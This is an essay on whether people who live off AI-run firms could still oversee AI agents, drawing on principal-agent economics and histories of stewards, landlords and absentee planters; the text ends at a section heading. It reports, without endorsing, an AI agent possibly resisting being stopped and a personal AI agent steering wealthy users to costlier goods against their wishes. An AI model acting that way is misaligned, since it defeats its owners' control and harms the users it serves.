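# Can people who no longer work still direct the AI that works for them?

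## What it takes to direct an agent

If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most productive work, most people may live as owners, voters or recipients of a public income while AI systems run the firms and offices that provide for them. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), an essay on who would hold power in such an economy, Fernando Borretti imagines the companies of 2036 as a handful of human executives above a mass of AI systems and robots. Shareholders own these companies and may sit on their boards, but the machines do the organising as well as the labour. People in that position would depend on work they neither did nor watched. Could they still judge it, check it, and replace whoever did it badly? Owners and rulers have faced the same question whenever others have managed things for them, and economists have terms for it.

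### Principals, agents and agency rent

An *agent* is a person, organisation or AI system that acts on behalf of a person or group, called the *principal*. Suppose twelve families own the flats in one building and hire a firm to manage it. The roof leaks, the firm pays a roofer £10,000 of the families' money, and the roofer gives £1,000 back to the firm. The families see the invoice and that the leak has stopped, but not the £1,000 payment. That payment is an *agency rent*, which is what an agent gains beyond normal pay because the principal cannot see or judge everything it does.

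A principal can also lose without anyone gaining. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear that more capable AI agents could leave people far worse off. Hanson uses "agency failure" for cases where a difficult relation leaves the principal with less of what it wanted. A manager who carelessly picks a bad roofer fits that description, even though the manager gains nothing.

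Delegation normally involves some loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the classic analysis by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and a residual loss that remains after both. A loyal agent would not remove the difficulty. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that, in the standard theory, a principal who knows as much as the agent can write a contract that makes even an agent with different goals serve her. But a principal who knows less may get the wrong result even from an agent whose incentives match her own. An AI manager with the right goals would therefore still need someone able to notice when it had misunderstood.

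### The four requirements

A *competent principal* gets roughly what it wants from its agents. To do so it needs four things:

- knowledge to judge the work;
- records that do not depend on the agent;
- power to replace the agent;
- a way for co-owners or citizens to decide together.

Any one of these can fail while the rest are in good order. The families may have every invoice, a contract they can end at a month's notice and a well-run residents' meeting, and still not know whether £10,000 is a fair price for a roof. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow on why this is so common: people choose an agent for specialised knowledge, and therefore "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". They can still check some of it. People who know nothing about roofing can ask for a second quotation, or see whether the roof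 leaks in the winter rain, although by then they will have paid.

If one of the families included a retired roofer who lived abroad, she would have the skill to judge the job at a glance, but she would see only the photographs that the managing firm chose to send. Her knowledge would be of little use without records from another source.

The families might instead know exactly what the firm takes but be unable to do anything about it, because the firm holds the only plans of the drains and no other firm will take the building. The firm can then raise its fee openly. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* distinguishes these monopoly rents from agency rents, but grants that a lack of competition contributes to both. Kolt also expects AI agents to be hard to replace, because stopping one in a high-stakes setting may cause heavy losses and a capable system might resist.

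Joint owners have to decide together, a requirement that a single owner doesn't face. An evening with the accounts might save the building £1,000, but only £83 of that goes to the family that gives up the evening. Benjamin Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested how much this matters in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some villages, Olken's team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. In others, it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, yet neither measure detectably reduced the total amount of missing money. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which came out of villagers' own pockets, but not missing materials, which made up most of the spending and which no villager had a personal reason to count. Olken cautiously interprets this as a sign of free-riding.

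### How often an owner must audit

Knowledge, records and the power to replace an agent come together in a small calculation. George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the basic rule: what deters an offender is, to a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size, so that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100. Apply this to an owner and a manager. In any year the manager can gain G by cheating. The owner audits in a share *a* of years, chosen at random, and an audit spots cheating with probability *q*. A manager whom the owner catches loses L, which covers everything: the money returned, the job, the good name. Cheating does not pay when

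*a* × *q* × L ≥ G.

Suppose G is 100 and L is 400. An owner who understands the business and has good records might have a *q* of 0.8. A cheating manager then expects to lose 320 from each audit, so the owner must audit about one year in three (100/320). If *q* is 0.25, the expected loss per audit is only 100, and the owner must audit every year. If *q* is below 0.25, no audit rate is enough. At a *q* of 0.2, for example, a manager audited every year expects to lose 80 and gain 100 by cheating, so a manager who does the sum will cheat and accept an occasional dismissal.

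The owner has to choose which years to audit unpredictably, because checking one year's books every three years on a fixed schedule gives the manager two safe years in between. L matters as much as *q*. If the owner has nobody else to hire, the manager has no reason to fear dismissal, and once L falls below 100, even a perfect auditor won't deter the manager.

In theory, a harsher penalty can make up for an owner's ignorance. With a *q* of 0.1, annual audits work if L is 1,000. Stigler gives reasons for doubt. If small and large thefts bring the same punishment, the thief may as well take the larger sum. Punishing innocent people also weakens the reason to stay honest, and an owner who cannot judge the work will probably accuse some honest managers. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns an honest manager with probability *f*. Honest managers then face an expected penalty too, and the condition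 becomes *a* × (*q* − *f*) × L ≥ G. If the owner's accusations are no better than guesses, *q* equals *f*, and no penalty will deter theft, however large it is.

Olken's villages are a real case of frequent audits that found little. Besides the invitations, Olken arranged for a random group of villages to be told in advance that government auditors would certainly come, instead of the usual chance of about 4 percent. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points, but almost 20 percent of spending was still missing in the audited villages, perhaps partly for reasons other than theft. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof that would support a prosecution, so *a* was as high as it could go while *q* stayed low. Officials in those villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, possibly to replace money they no longer dared to take. Olken could measure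 all this only because engineers had dug samples out of the finished roads and priced the materials themselves.

An owner with a low *q* can hire an auditor with a high one, but the auditor is then a second agent whose work the owner also has to judge. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution for the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that 29 percent of these audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. A technical agency repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended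 on their accuracy. False reports of compliance became 80 percent less likely at these plants, and the plants cut their pollution.

These changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the result. Still, the regulator achieved it without becoming better at measuring than its auditors, by comparing two readings of the same thing taken by people the plant did not pay. Somebody has to trust the technical agency, so the chain of checkers has no natural end, but each checker can be easier to check than the one before.

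It is unclear what L would be for an AI agent. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "don't necessarily care about money", and adds that making them care would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many AI failures also come from a lack of ability, which penalties can't fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds incentive pay useless here and relies instead on human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do. Threats may not work on AI agents, but someone still has to find their faults, and harmful behaviour can be hard to see even when nobody intends it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines "adversarial delegation" as a personal AI agent recommending more expensive goods to users whose data suggest wealth, even when they ask it not to. A user who sees only her own recommendations could not detect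 this. She would need other users' results or a second AI system to check the first. Kolt warns that AI monitors are open to the same faults as the agents they watch.

### Smith on landlords, Weber on rulers

The suspicion that an easy income makes people poor judges goes back at least to Adam Smith. In *Of the Rent of Land*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he divided society into people who live by rent, by wages and by profit. Landlords are the only group "whose revenue costs them neither labour nor care". Smith thought their security made them indolent, and that indolence left them "not only ignorant, but incapable of that application of mind" needed to foresee the effects of a public regulation. Merchants took advantage of this, he wrote, and country gentlemen gave up their own interest because they honestly came to believe that what suited the merchants suited the public.

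Smith offers this as an observation, without supporting cases, and he is discussing landlords more as a political class than as employers of stewards. Earlier in the chapter, he does remark that landlords sometimes accept too little rent, more often from ignorance than from generosity. In the same passage as the observation, he says that wage labourers have no time to inform themselves and too little education to judge what they hear, so he did not think that work alone makes people competent. He considers merchants and manufacturers, who spend their lives on "plans and projects", the sharp-witted group. If Smith was right, practice in making decisions keeps a person competent, and many jobs give little of it. People whom AI released from work would have the time that Smith's labourers lacked, but it is less certain that they would get the practice.

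The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) traced the same weakness to a lack of expertise rather than to idleness. In *Economy and Society* (excerpted in *The Anthropology of the State*), he describes the political "master" as a dilettante facing the expert, whether that master is a voting people, a parliament, an elected president or an absolute king. Frederick the Great of Prussia, who called himself the first servant of the state, issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials also widen the gap on purpose by keeping their knowledge secret, and in Weber's view they prefer a parliament that knows too little to do much.

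Weber also saw ways to narrow the gap. A constitutional king controls his officials better than an absolute one because he learns things from public criticism that they have not told him. Rulers have also set up councils in which experts check one another. A queue of candidates for promotion makes any single official easy to replace, though nobody can replace the whole apparatus at once. These methods rely on independent information and the power of dismissal rather than the ruler's own expertise, so they offer some hope to principals who will never know as much as their agents. Smith's landlords had a harder problem if they could not apply their minds well enough to use such help.

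### Leverage, the state's interest and competence

Discussions of a future without work often conflate three fears. One is the loss of *leverage*, the power that comes from being able to withhold something others need, such as labour. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2026), Borretti argues that this fear is justified. Factory workers can stop the machines, lorry drivers can halt the economy, and police officers can stand aside while a protest brings down a government. Borretti's rule is that a group has political power when it controls either violence or necessary work, and can also coordinate. Medieval peasants grew the food but were too scattered and illiterate to coordinate. Once AI systems do the necessary work, people may well find new jobs in care, teaching or the arts, but a strike by fitness instructors, for example, would not halt the economy. AI surveillance would also make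 coordination harder, and AI weapons would make revolt hopeless.

Borretti raises the objection that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming less free. Borretti replies that a minority still does the physical work, and that everyone else benefits from that minority's power. In France, for example, strikers in a fifth of the economy can paralyse the rest. Borretti admits that this is hard to falsify, since democracy could look healthy until machines replace the last of these workers. Weber gives another reason to be careful about linking work to power, since slaves would have ruled every society that lived on their labour if being indispensable were enough. That fits Borretti's rule, which also requires coordination, but it means that necessary work has often brought little power to the people who do it. Borretti also lists ways the prediction might fail,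 starting with institutional inertia as the most likely.

A related fear is that a government that relies on taxes from AI firms may see less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. Some writers call this argument the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil states.

People can lose the competence to direct an agent while keeping their bargaining power and their legal rights. Dockers can shut a port without being able to read the port company's accounts. An heir can hold an undisputed legal right to dismiss a trustee and have no idea whether to use it. Borretti's other essay describes a scene in which the humans in nominal control receive a report and a list of choices from AI systems that can predict every word of their answer. Those humans could have all their formal powers and still direct nothing. Competence also has limits, because the power to replace an agent depends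 on courts and officials who will enforce the dismissal. Borretti argues that a state with no need of shareholders could treat their shares as worthless, and competence would not help an owner who had lost their rights in this way.

### Reading the historical cases

Landowners, absentee planters, stipended warriors, kings, oil states and heirs all lived off work that others did or managed, and their history is the closest we have to evidence about people who would live off AI. Failures are overrepresented in it, because a steward who robs an estate leaves behind lawsuits, angry letters and a bankrupt family, which attract more attention than the account books of one who ran it honestly for forty years. Famous failures are therefore a bad guide to how often delegation fails. They are more useful for finding out which of the four requirements was no longer met, and whether an owner who had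 kept meeting it would have done better.

Idle owners also tended to differ from working ones in other ways. Landlords who did no work were usually rich, and a steward can rob a rich family for decades before it notices. Absentees lived far from their property, and heirs came into estates without having shown a talent for running one. When such an owner loses control, leisure may have had little to do with it. Sometimes a family gives up management because the estate is already failing. The best comparisons hold some of these factors constant, by comparing idle owners who stayed at home with those who left, or one group before and after it stopped working. Another useful comparison is with working owners who hired the same sort of manager. They misjudge their agents too, so an idle class's losses mean little on their own.

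Old estates and courts are a fair guide to what happens to the people at the top when others do the managing. They are a much weaker guide to how an AI manager would behave, because the agents in these histories were human. They wanted money and position, feared dismissal, and could hide only as much as a person can keep track of.

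## English and Irish landowners and their stewards

From 1660 until the late nineteenth century, a few thousand families owned much of England's farmland and let it to tenants. Many lived elsewhere for part of the year and left a steward in charge, a hired manager who collected the rents and dealt with everyone on the estate. They received their income whether or not they worked, yet the surviving evidence suggests that many of them could direct a steward well enough. They still ceased to be the country's richest group, because most of the new wealth of the nineteenth century came from things they did not own.

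### What stewards did and who they were

The best evidence about these stewards is their letters. *Stewards, Lords and People* (Hainsworth 1992) draws on more than 10,000 letters between stewards and their masters in later Stuart England (about 1660 to 1714), about estates as far apart as Northumberland and Cornwall. A steward let the farms and looked after whatever else the family owned, which might include mills, quarries or a rabbit warren. He supervised building work, guarded the woods and handed out the family's charity. He also reported on the neighbourhood. In one letter in the book, written from Tamworth in 1711, John Mainewaring said he had a list of more than two hundred families there in want. The job varied with the property. Hainsworth's chapter *The whole duty of a steward* contrasts estates of several dozen manors, where a chief steward commanded understewards and many servants,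 with single manors that a country attorney ran as a sideline.

Sending the rent to an owner in London was one of the hardest parts of a steward's job. *Stewards, Lords and People* explains that the country had no national network of banks and that highwaymen worked the roads around the capital. If a steward held on to £500 for two months, an owner in London could not have told from the delay whether he was waiting for a safe way to send it or lending it out at interest.

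Owners therefore took care over whom they hired. According to Hainsworth's chapter *The steward's career*, they looked for men of substance, education and experience, either gentlemen or well-off farmers. Such a man had a large L in the audit calculation, because if he was dismissed for theft he would lose his salary, his good name and his local standing, which rose with his employer's rank. Some owners worried less about theft than that the steward might side with the tenants. Viscount Cholmondeley wrote to William Adams in 1679 that he hoped for proof that Adams loved "a gentleman's interest more than the clowns'", meaning the country people's. But a steward had to get on with the tenants, because open conflict with them would have harmed the estate.

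### Checking a steward by post

Sir John Lowther, a landowner whom Hainsworth quotes, admitted to his steward that "'tis from you alone that I can have any punctual account" of how his work was going. Lowther lacked records that did not depend on the agent, which are one of the four requirements. Other owners came closer to having such records.

Sir Marmaduke Constable owned Everingham, an estate in Yorkshire, and wrote home from London and the Continent between 1730 and 1743. Hull History Centre's *Letters from Sir Marmaduke Constable, London and the Continent* describes his letters as dealing with the estate and its finances, but also with horses, hounds and wine. The replies from his steward, the priest John Potts, fill 123 folios. Potts's account book also survives. Hull History Centre's *Steward's account book (John Potts)* records that it also contains copies of letters from Constable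 and two other men, and a copy of the instructions Robert Usher received in June 1730 for work to be done while Constable was away. Constable also wrote to Usher himself. He therefore had a second man on the estate, and a written list of orders that he could later compare with what Potts had paid for.

The family also kept rentals, receipts, surveys and valuations, in series that date back to the sixteenth century and earlier, according to Archives Hub, a catalogue of British archives. These papers are most useful together. A rental lists what each tenant owes, so it shows how much the steward should have collected. Receipts come from the people he paid. A survey gives the size and value of each farm, so an owner can compare it with the rental to see whether the steward has let a good farm cheaply to a friend. Suppose the rental adds up to £1,000, and the steward sends £900 and explains that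 two tenants are behind. The owner can't tell from the steward's own book whether this is true, but can ask the two tenants on a summer visit.

Some owners divided the work between several agents. Lord Egremont of Petworth in Sussex co-ordinated a set of agents, with a different arrangement on each estate. Webster (2011), a doctoral thesis on his estates, concludes that he was neither a hands-on improver nor a neglectful absentee. Other owners kept particular decisions for themselves. In 1838 a farmer named William Sinden applied for a farm in Penhurst, an east Sussex parish of about a hundred people. The Earl of Ashburnham hesitated because he had heard that Sinden had two sons of working age, who would take work from local labourers. To raise that objection, the earl needed to know the parish and to have heard about the sons, but he did not need to be an expert farmer.

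Letters like these give a flattering picture of owners, because those who never wrote to their stewards left none. Historians can learn from the letters how an attentive owner managed from a distance, but not how many owners were attentive.

The Milton estate near Peterborough gives a rough indication of how well one steward served his employer. *Correspondence of Lord FitzWilliam of Milton and Francis Guybon, His Steward, 1697-1709* (Hainsworth and Walker, 1990) contains the letters between FitzWilliam and Guybon, who had worked for him since before 1678. The National Archives' *Wentworth-Fitzwilliam family of Milton* shows that the estate gained Northborough and Lolham in 1681–2 and Maxey in 1699, while Guybon worked for him. The family would probably not have been buying land if its steward had been ruining it, although the money could have come from outside the estate.

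### Public office and family settlements

Many absent owners were busy elsewhere. Hainsworth's chapter *Tending the interest* finds that absence rose markedly after 1660, partly because Parliament had become a permanent institution that landowners left home to attend. Stewards helped get landowners elected. When a member died in 1698, Sir James Ashe asked his steward, John Snow, what support he could raise, and offered to come down at once and stand for the seat. Three years later Lord Cholmondeley told Adams to gather support for two likely candidates and send him the name of anyone who refused.

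Landowners also served as justices of the peace, the unpaid magistrates who tried minor offences and supervised poor relief in their counties. The work required them to weigh one person's word against another's and question officials about money. This practice may well have made them better at reading their stewards' letters, though none of these sources measures the effect. If it did, public work kept these owners from the indolence that Adam Smith blamed for landlords' ignorance, even though they had no need to earn a living.

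A legal arrangement called the strict settlement also limited the damage a bad owner could do. Under it, the man in possession of an estate held it only for his lifetime. He could spend the rents but could not sell the land, which had to pass whole to his eldest son. The same deed usually fixed an income for his widow and sums of money for his other children. When the heir came of age, he and his father could agree to end the settlement, but the father commonly offered him an allowance to sign a new one, which bound the next generation in the same way. A foolish heir, or one whose steward robbed him, could therefore lose years of income without losing the estate.

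An owner who had no right to sell his land could still borrow against it. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, an economic study of why the landed class fell behind, point out that a mortgage was the only way many such owners could in effect run down their land. An observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. Most of the borrowing paid for the owners' way of life rather than for improvements, and some of it paid for the family allowances that the settlements required.

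### Ireland: absence and debt

Ireland has long been the standard example of the harm absentee landowners do to a country. The Age of George III's *Land-holding in Ireland 1760-1880*, a history page that draws on the historian Michael Winstanley, partly disputes this. Between a third and a half of Irish landowners were absentees before 1845, but many of them lived elsewhere in Ireland, and owners who lived on or near their estates held half the country. Anyone with several estates had to be an absentee on all but one, and absence was common in England too. In parts of Lincolnshire in the mid-nineteenth century, only 7 percent of parishes had a substantial landowner living there permanently.

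The page also disputes that absence led to bad management. Some tenants appealed over a steward's head to the distant owner when the steward pressed them too hard. Such appeals would have told the owner things the steward had good reason to leave out. Some of the most notorious landlords of the Land War, the tenant revolt of 1879–82, lived on their estates all year. Permanent absentees tended to own more land and be financially safer, so they had less need to raise rents and more money to spend on improvements. This comparison suggests that an owner's solvency mattered more than where he lived, though absence may have done harm that wealth hid.

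Almost all Irish landowners were in debt. For example, a landowner might collect £10,000 a year in rent and owe £7,000 of it in interest and family payments. If rents fell by 30 percent, he would have nothing left to live on. If they fell further, money he spent on draining a field would mainly help his creditors. Selling a third of the estate might save him, but a settlement might forbid the sale, and a buyer would in any case worry about old claims on the land. The estate would then decay even if his steward were honest.

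The famine that began in 1845 put owners in this position all over the country. Thousands of small tenants stopped paying. Poor relief was funded by a tax on local property, and landlords had to pay it for holdings worth less than £4 a year. Some landlords evicted tenants to reduce the number of paupers they would have to support.

The Encumbered Estates Act of 1849 created a court that could sell an indebted estate at the request of the owner or a creditor, settle the debts from the proceeds and give the buyer a title free of earlier claims. The four requirements concern an owner's control over an agent, and they assume the owner is able to use it. The Irish experience suggests that there must also be some way to transfer property from an owner who can no longer look after it. Bankruptcy normally does this for a business, but settlements and uncertain titles had long prevented it from working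 for land.

### How land lost its lead

English landowners avoided a collapse of this kind, but they fell behind. Doepke and Zilibotti collect figures from several historians. In 1810 the average gentleman was more than three times as rich as the average merchant or industrialist, and by 1875 he was 16 percent poorer. Of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 leaving more than £1 million, 95 percent were landowners. Of the 273 who did so between 1900 and 1939, only 7 percent belonged to the landed elite.

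Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell by 27 percent by 1910, when they were still more than twice their 1790 level. Landowners became richer over this period, but other people became rich much faster.

Probate records, the official valuations of what people leave at death, partly support this. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses them for all the hereditary peers that have them. In these records, peers' average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to the wider economy, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) dates the decline from the end of the First World War. The decline is hard to date partly because governments gave peerages to very rich businessmen,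 whose fortunes raised the average between the wars. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts the average at over £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century and about £5 million later.

Bond and Morton also find no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. But their figures leave out land under settlement, which was most of what the old families owned, so the families' measured wealth could easily fail to follow land prices even if their total wealth did.

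### Families that learned to enjoy leisure

Rich families with good stewards and rising rents might have bought into industry. Doepke and Zilibotti offer a formal explanation of why so few did. In their model, adult life has two halves. A person consumes c₁ and c₂ in them and works for a share n₁ and n₂ of the time, and the person's satisfaction over both halves is

(1 − B)[log c₁ + A(1 − n₁)] + B[log c₂ + A(1 − n₂)].

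Parents love their children and can, with some effort, shape two traits in them to suit the lives they expect them to lead. One is the taste for leisure (A), or how much a person enjoys free time. The other is patience (B), or how much weight a person gives the second half of life.

In the paper's simulation, an artisan earns twice as much in the second half of adult life as in the first. Parents who teach a future artisan patience make the child care more about the later years, when there will be most to enjoy. A landed family has little reason to do the same, because its rents stay much the same throughout life. But its children will have a great deal of free time, so they will benefit from lessons in riding or music for decades. After some generations, the classes differ in character, even though everyone in the model started out the same.

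Then a new way to invest appears unexpectedly. The artisans are patient and used to hard work, so they put money into it, while the landowners go on spending their rents. The artisans' grandchildren inherit capital, no longer depend on their own labour, and come to enjoy leisure as much as the landowners do. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a merchant family in decline. They cite a study of 1,149 British business leaders in which third-generation owners did clearly worse than founders.

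In the model's simulation, the return on the new capital depends partly on how much effort the owner puts into supervising the business. It is 0.35 + 0.07√n, where n is that effort. An owner who devotes every hour to the business earns 0.42 on each unit invested, while one who does nothing earns 0.35, or five-sixths as much. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that landed families in this model miss out because they never invest, rather than because their managers cheat them.

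The evidence supports some of this. Peers and gentry made up 2.3 percent of the founders of large industrial firms between 1750 and 1850, while the middle classes made up 85 percent. Since peers and gentry were about 1.4 percent of the population, they were slightly over-represented, but there were very few of them for a group that held so much of the nation's wealth. Lack of technical knowledge does not explain their scarcity well, since 22 percent of the founders were the sons of farmers, and mines, canals and railways all needed land. Landed families had also shown little interest in government bonds or East India Company shares, which anyone with money could buy without leaving home.

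Younger sons provide another test because they had no estate to keep them busy. Among Cambridge graduates, most of whom came from landed families, the paper's figures show none going into banking or business before 1850 and about 60 percent entering the Church. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a son who meant to become a merchant had little reason to take a Cambridge degree.

Doepke and Zilibotti acknowledge that a social rule would produce much the same behaviour. A gentleman who liked hard work might still have avoided trade for fear of losing his friends. In support of their view, they note that gentlemanly tastes spread to the middle classes, who could not gain aristocratic privileges by copying them. The probate records are also inconclusive. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* finds that the gap between businessmen's peerages and old landed ones disappears over time, and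 interprets this as evidence that outside forces, above all post-war politics and taxes, did more damage than aristocratic habits. But the gap would also have closed if business families had grown fond of leisure.

### From landowners to owners of AI

The landowners' decline is the basis of an argument against expecting humans to stay in charge of an AI economy simply because they will own its capital. The landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's capital and control of Parliament, the argument goes, and within two centuries they were a minor force, even where nobody took their land by violence. Human owners of today's capital could lose their power too, for four reasons.

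The main form of capital may change. Factories and railways could grow far faster than farms, and a family with ten thousand acres did not automatically own a share of them. Computing power and AI systems might outgrow today's property in the same way.

Buying a share of everything may not protect owners from this, because the fastest growth often happens in new firms that sell no shares. Early industrialists usually needed little money to start and then reinvested their profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. Today, an investor with shares in every company on the stock market would also miss a start-up that finances itself.

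Some of the gains then go to newcomers, even if they have to rent what they need from the old owners. A landowner who knows farming may ask £60 a year for a field by a river, because a farmer could earn £70 from it. A man who wants to build a mill there knows he can make £500. He pays the £60 and uses the rest to build a second mill. Landowners could take nearly everything a farm produced because they knew what it could produce, and they lost that advantage when people found new uses for land.

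The last reason is that managers know more than owners. An investor with a small stake in a thousand companies cannot follow any one of them closely, while each company's managers work on it full-time. AI managers would be even faster and better informed, so people could keep their shares long after losing any real say in how the companies are run.

Supporters of the argument sometimes add that even a tiny leak must eventually dilute the original owners to nothing. That is true but much less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the economy grows by a proportion *g* in some period, and newcomers take a fraction *ℓ* of the growth on the old owners' capital. The old owners' share of the whole is then multiplied by

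(1 + *g*(1 − *ℓ*)) / (1 + *g*).

Each time the economy doubles, *g* is 1. If the leak, *ℓ*, is 1 percent, the old owners' share falls by half a percent per doubling and takes about 138 doublings to halve. If newcomers take half the growth, the share falls by a quarter per doubling. After three doublings, the old owners have 42 percent of their original share, but they are more than three times as rich as before. The argument therefore depends on the leak being large.

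Spending has the same effect as a leak. An owner who spends the whole return on his capital has an *ℓ* of 1, and his share halves every time the economy doubles. Doepke and Zilibotti describe the landed families in roughly this way, so their account is consistent with the argument about AI. Newcomers took much of the growth, and the old families spent most of what they received.

Critics reply that the heirs of the British nobility are still rich on average. This is true of the families that survived, but it leaves out the aristocracies that revolutions destroyed. A better objection is that mill owners were independent people who kept what they earned, while AI systems cannot own property under present law. If AI systems reliably served their owners, people's capital would come with its own expert managers, as though every landowner had employed a loyal industrialist. Some gains might still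 go to whichever humans controlled the newest systems, but whether any went to AI would depend on whether the owners could direct it.

### Losing an agent or losing weight

The landowners' history supports the first three reasons much better than the fourth. Most of the men who overtook them were outsiders, or tenants who had signed a lease and kept to it, rather than their stewards. If stewards had been taking the growth in rents, owners' fortunes should have shrunk while rents were rising, but peers' wealth held up even through the farming depression. Even an honest steward did not protect an owner from falling behind. He had been hired to look after land, and his reports could be fully accurate without mentioning that cotton now paid better. He also had no reason to recommend selling the estate that employed him.

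Landowners probably added to the loss by simplifying their own task. In the thirteenth century, when lords farmed much of their land directly, stewards had handbooks on how to run it. *The rise of the estate steward*, the first chapter of Hainsworth's book, suggests that the office may have mattered less once lords gave up direct farming later in the Middle Ages. A landlord who lets a farm for a fixed rent only has to notice whether the money arrives, without judging how well the tenant ploughs. Landowners later treated industry the same way. Doepke and Zilibotti quote the historian W. D. Rubinstein, who found that aristocrats with blast furnaces on their land tended to lease them out rather than run them through salaried managers. Those who allowed mines and railways on their estates usually insisted on regular payments and would not commit to financing further growth.

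These contracts were easy to enforce, but they gave most of the growth to the tenant. Even in agriculture, tenant farmers carried out almost all the investment and innovation of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. An owner could have kept the profits by running the furnace through a manager, but only if he could tell good ironmaking from bad. People who live off AI may face the same choice. A fixed payment from an AI-run company would be simple to check, but a share of its profits would be worth little to someone who could not tell whether the accounts were true. Landowners could at least reach their fields within a few days, while sugar planters who lived in Britain had to rely on managers across an ocean.

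## Absentee sugar planters and the agents who ran their estates

Many owners of sugar estates in the British Caribbean lived in Britain and had agents run their estates. An attorney held the owner's legal authority on the island, made the commercial decisions and usually hired the staff. Under him, a manager and one or more overseers ran the estate from day to day. Enslaved people did the work. They were victims of this system, not its agents, and higher output generally meant forcing more labour from them. The historian Trevor Burnard writes that they worked harder than any other group in the eighteenth century, for less reward. Saying that agents ran these estates well therefore means only that the owners got what they wanted.

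A planter in Britain who wrote to the island of Nevis waited at least three months for an answer, even outside the hurricane season. If distance alone kept owners from directing their agents, the effect should be clear on sugar estates.

### From the owner to the overseer

*The Mountravers Plantation Community*, a history of the Pinney family's estate on Nevis, describes the attorneys who managed estates for absent owners. They were usually fellow planters. Most earned a commission on the sugar they shipped, and some also received an annual fee, though John Pretor Pinney expected his friends to do the job unpaid and was annoyed when one of them mentioned money. Good attorneys were scarce. One planter explained in 1772 that an industrious man would be busy with his own affairs, while an idle man who neglected his own would hardly look after someone else's. An owner who could not find another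 attorney could not easily dismiss the one he had.

A commission on sugar also gave an attorney a reason to care more about output than profit. If he earned 5 percent of the sugar's value and spent £100 of the owner's money to produce an extra £60 worth of sugar, he would gain £3 and the owner would lose £43.

The manager below him planned the work, kept the stores, decided on punishments and wrote up the accounts. Pinney wanted these accounts examined and approved every January, partly so he would have a signed set if the manager died. There was an overseer's book as well as the manager's. The attorneys wrote to Pinney separately, and he expected both them and his managers to include the island's gossip, which gave him a second view of events. After several disappointments he also wrote longer instructions and kept adding new letters to a red book of standing orders.

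The arrangement had weak points. Overseers seldom wrote to the owner, so complaints about a manager normally had to go through that manager. Some owners also gave one man two posts. In the 1820s John Swindell managed Lord Combermere's estate on St Kitts and was agent for the one on Nevis. He could make consistent decisions for both but was less accountable than two men would have been.

Pinney had lived on Nevis and could judge much of what he read, but his son Charles had never managed an estate. When Charles visited the island, he consulted Henry Ransford, the manager of another estate, but left him to get on with his work. This pleased Ransford, though a manager's approval is not much evidence of good control. Ransford and his colleagues also depended on enslaved people who knew more than they did, and used violence to make them apply that knowledge. An observer in Jamaica in the 1830s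 wrote that managers generally worked through enslaved headmen, who understood the routine far better, and that he had known black workers to run estates very well for weeks without any white manager.

### The "curse" and Higman's reply

Contemporaries often described the agents as thieves. Janet Schaw, who visited the islands, thought managers lived like princes at the expense of "their thoughtless masters". John Luffman, writing from Antigua in the 1780s, accused them of using estate land and workers to grow vegetables for their own profit.

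*‘The Curse of the Caribbean’?* (Smith and Forster, 2018) traces the argument that absentee ownership ruined the estates, from Edward Long's history of Jamaica (1774) to twentieth-century scholars. Lowell Ragatz linked absence with neglect and old-fashioned farming in 1931. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), called absentee landlordism "the curse of the Caribbean". On this view, an owner who could not see his estate left his agents free to cheat him or let it decline.

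The historian Barry Higman rejected much of this in *Plantation Jamaica* (2005), a study of the attorneys that follows Simon Taylor at Golden Grove and Isaac Jackson at Montpelier. He argues that attorneys wanted to protect their professional reputations, and that well-designed contracts brought their interests closer to the owners'. He says they used their skill to coerce more labour from the enslaved, producing enough to support an absent owner, and he does not defend this.

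Smith and Forster cite contracts of this kind from the Lascelles family's estates on Barbados, which in the 1790s offered agents three-year terms with bonuses that rose with performance. The agents also had to sign a bond, a promise to pay a sum of money if they failed in their duties. In the audit calculation, a bond increases L, the loss a cheating agent suffers when the owner catches him.

Higman could not directly measure whether estates did better under attorneys, because the Jamaican records contain little about estates that owners ran themselves. He found that estates under attorneys in 1832 were less likely to have failed by 1847, after the end of slavery. But attorneys tended to run the large estates on the best land, and many of the abandoned estates were small and marginal, so the difference in survival is weak evidence of how well attorneys managed.

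### Comparing each estate with itself

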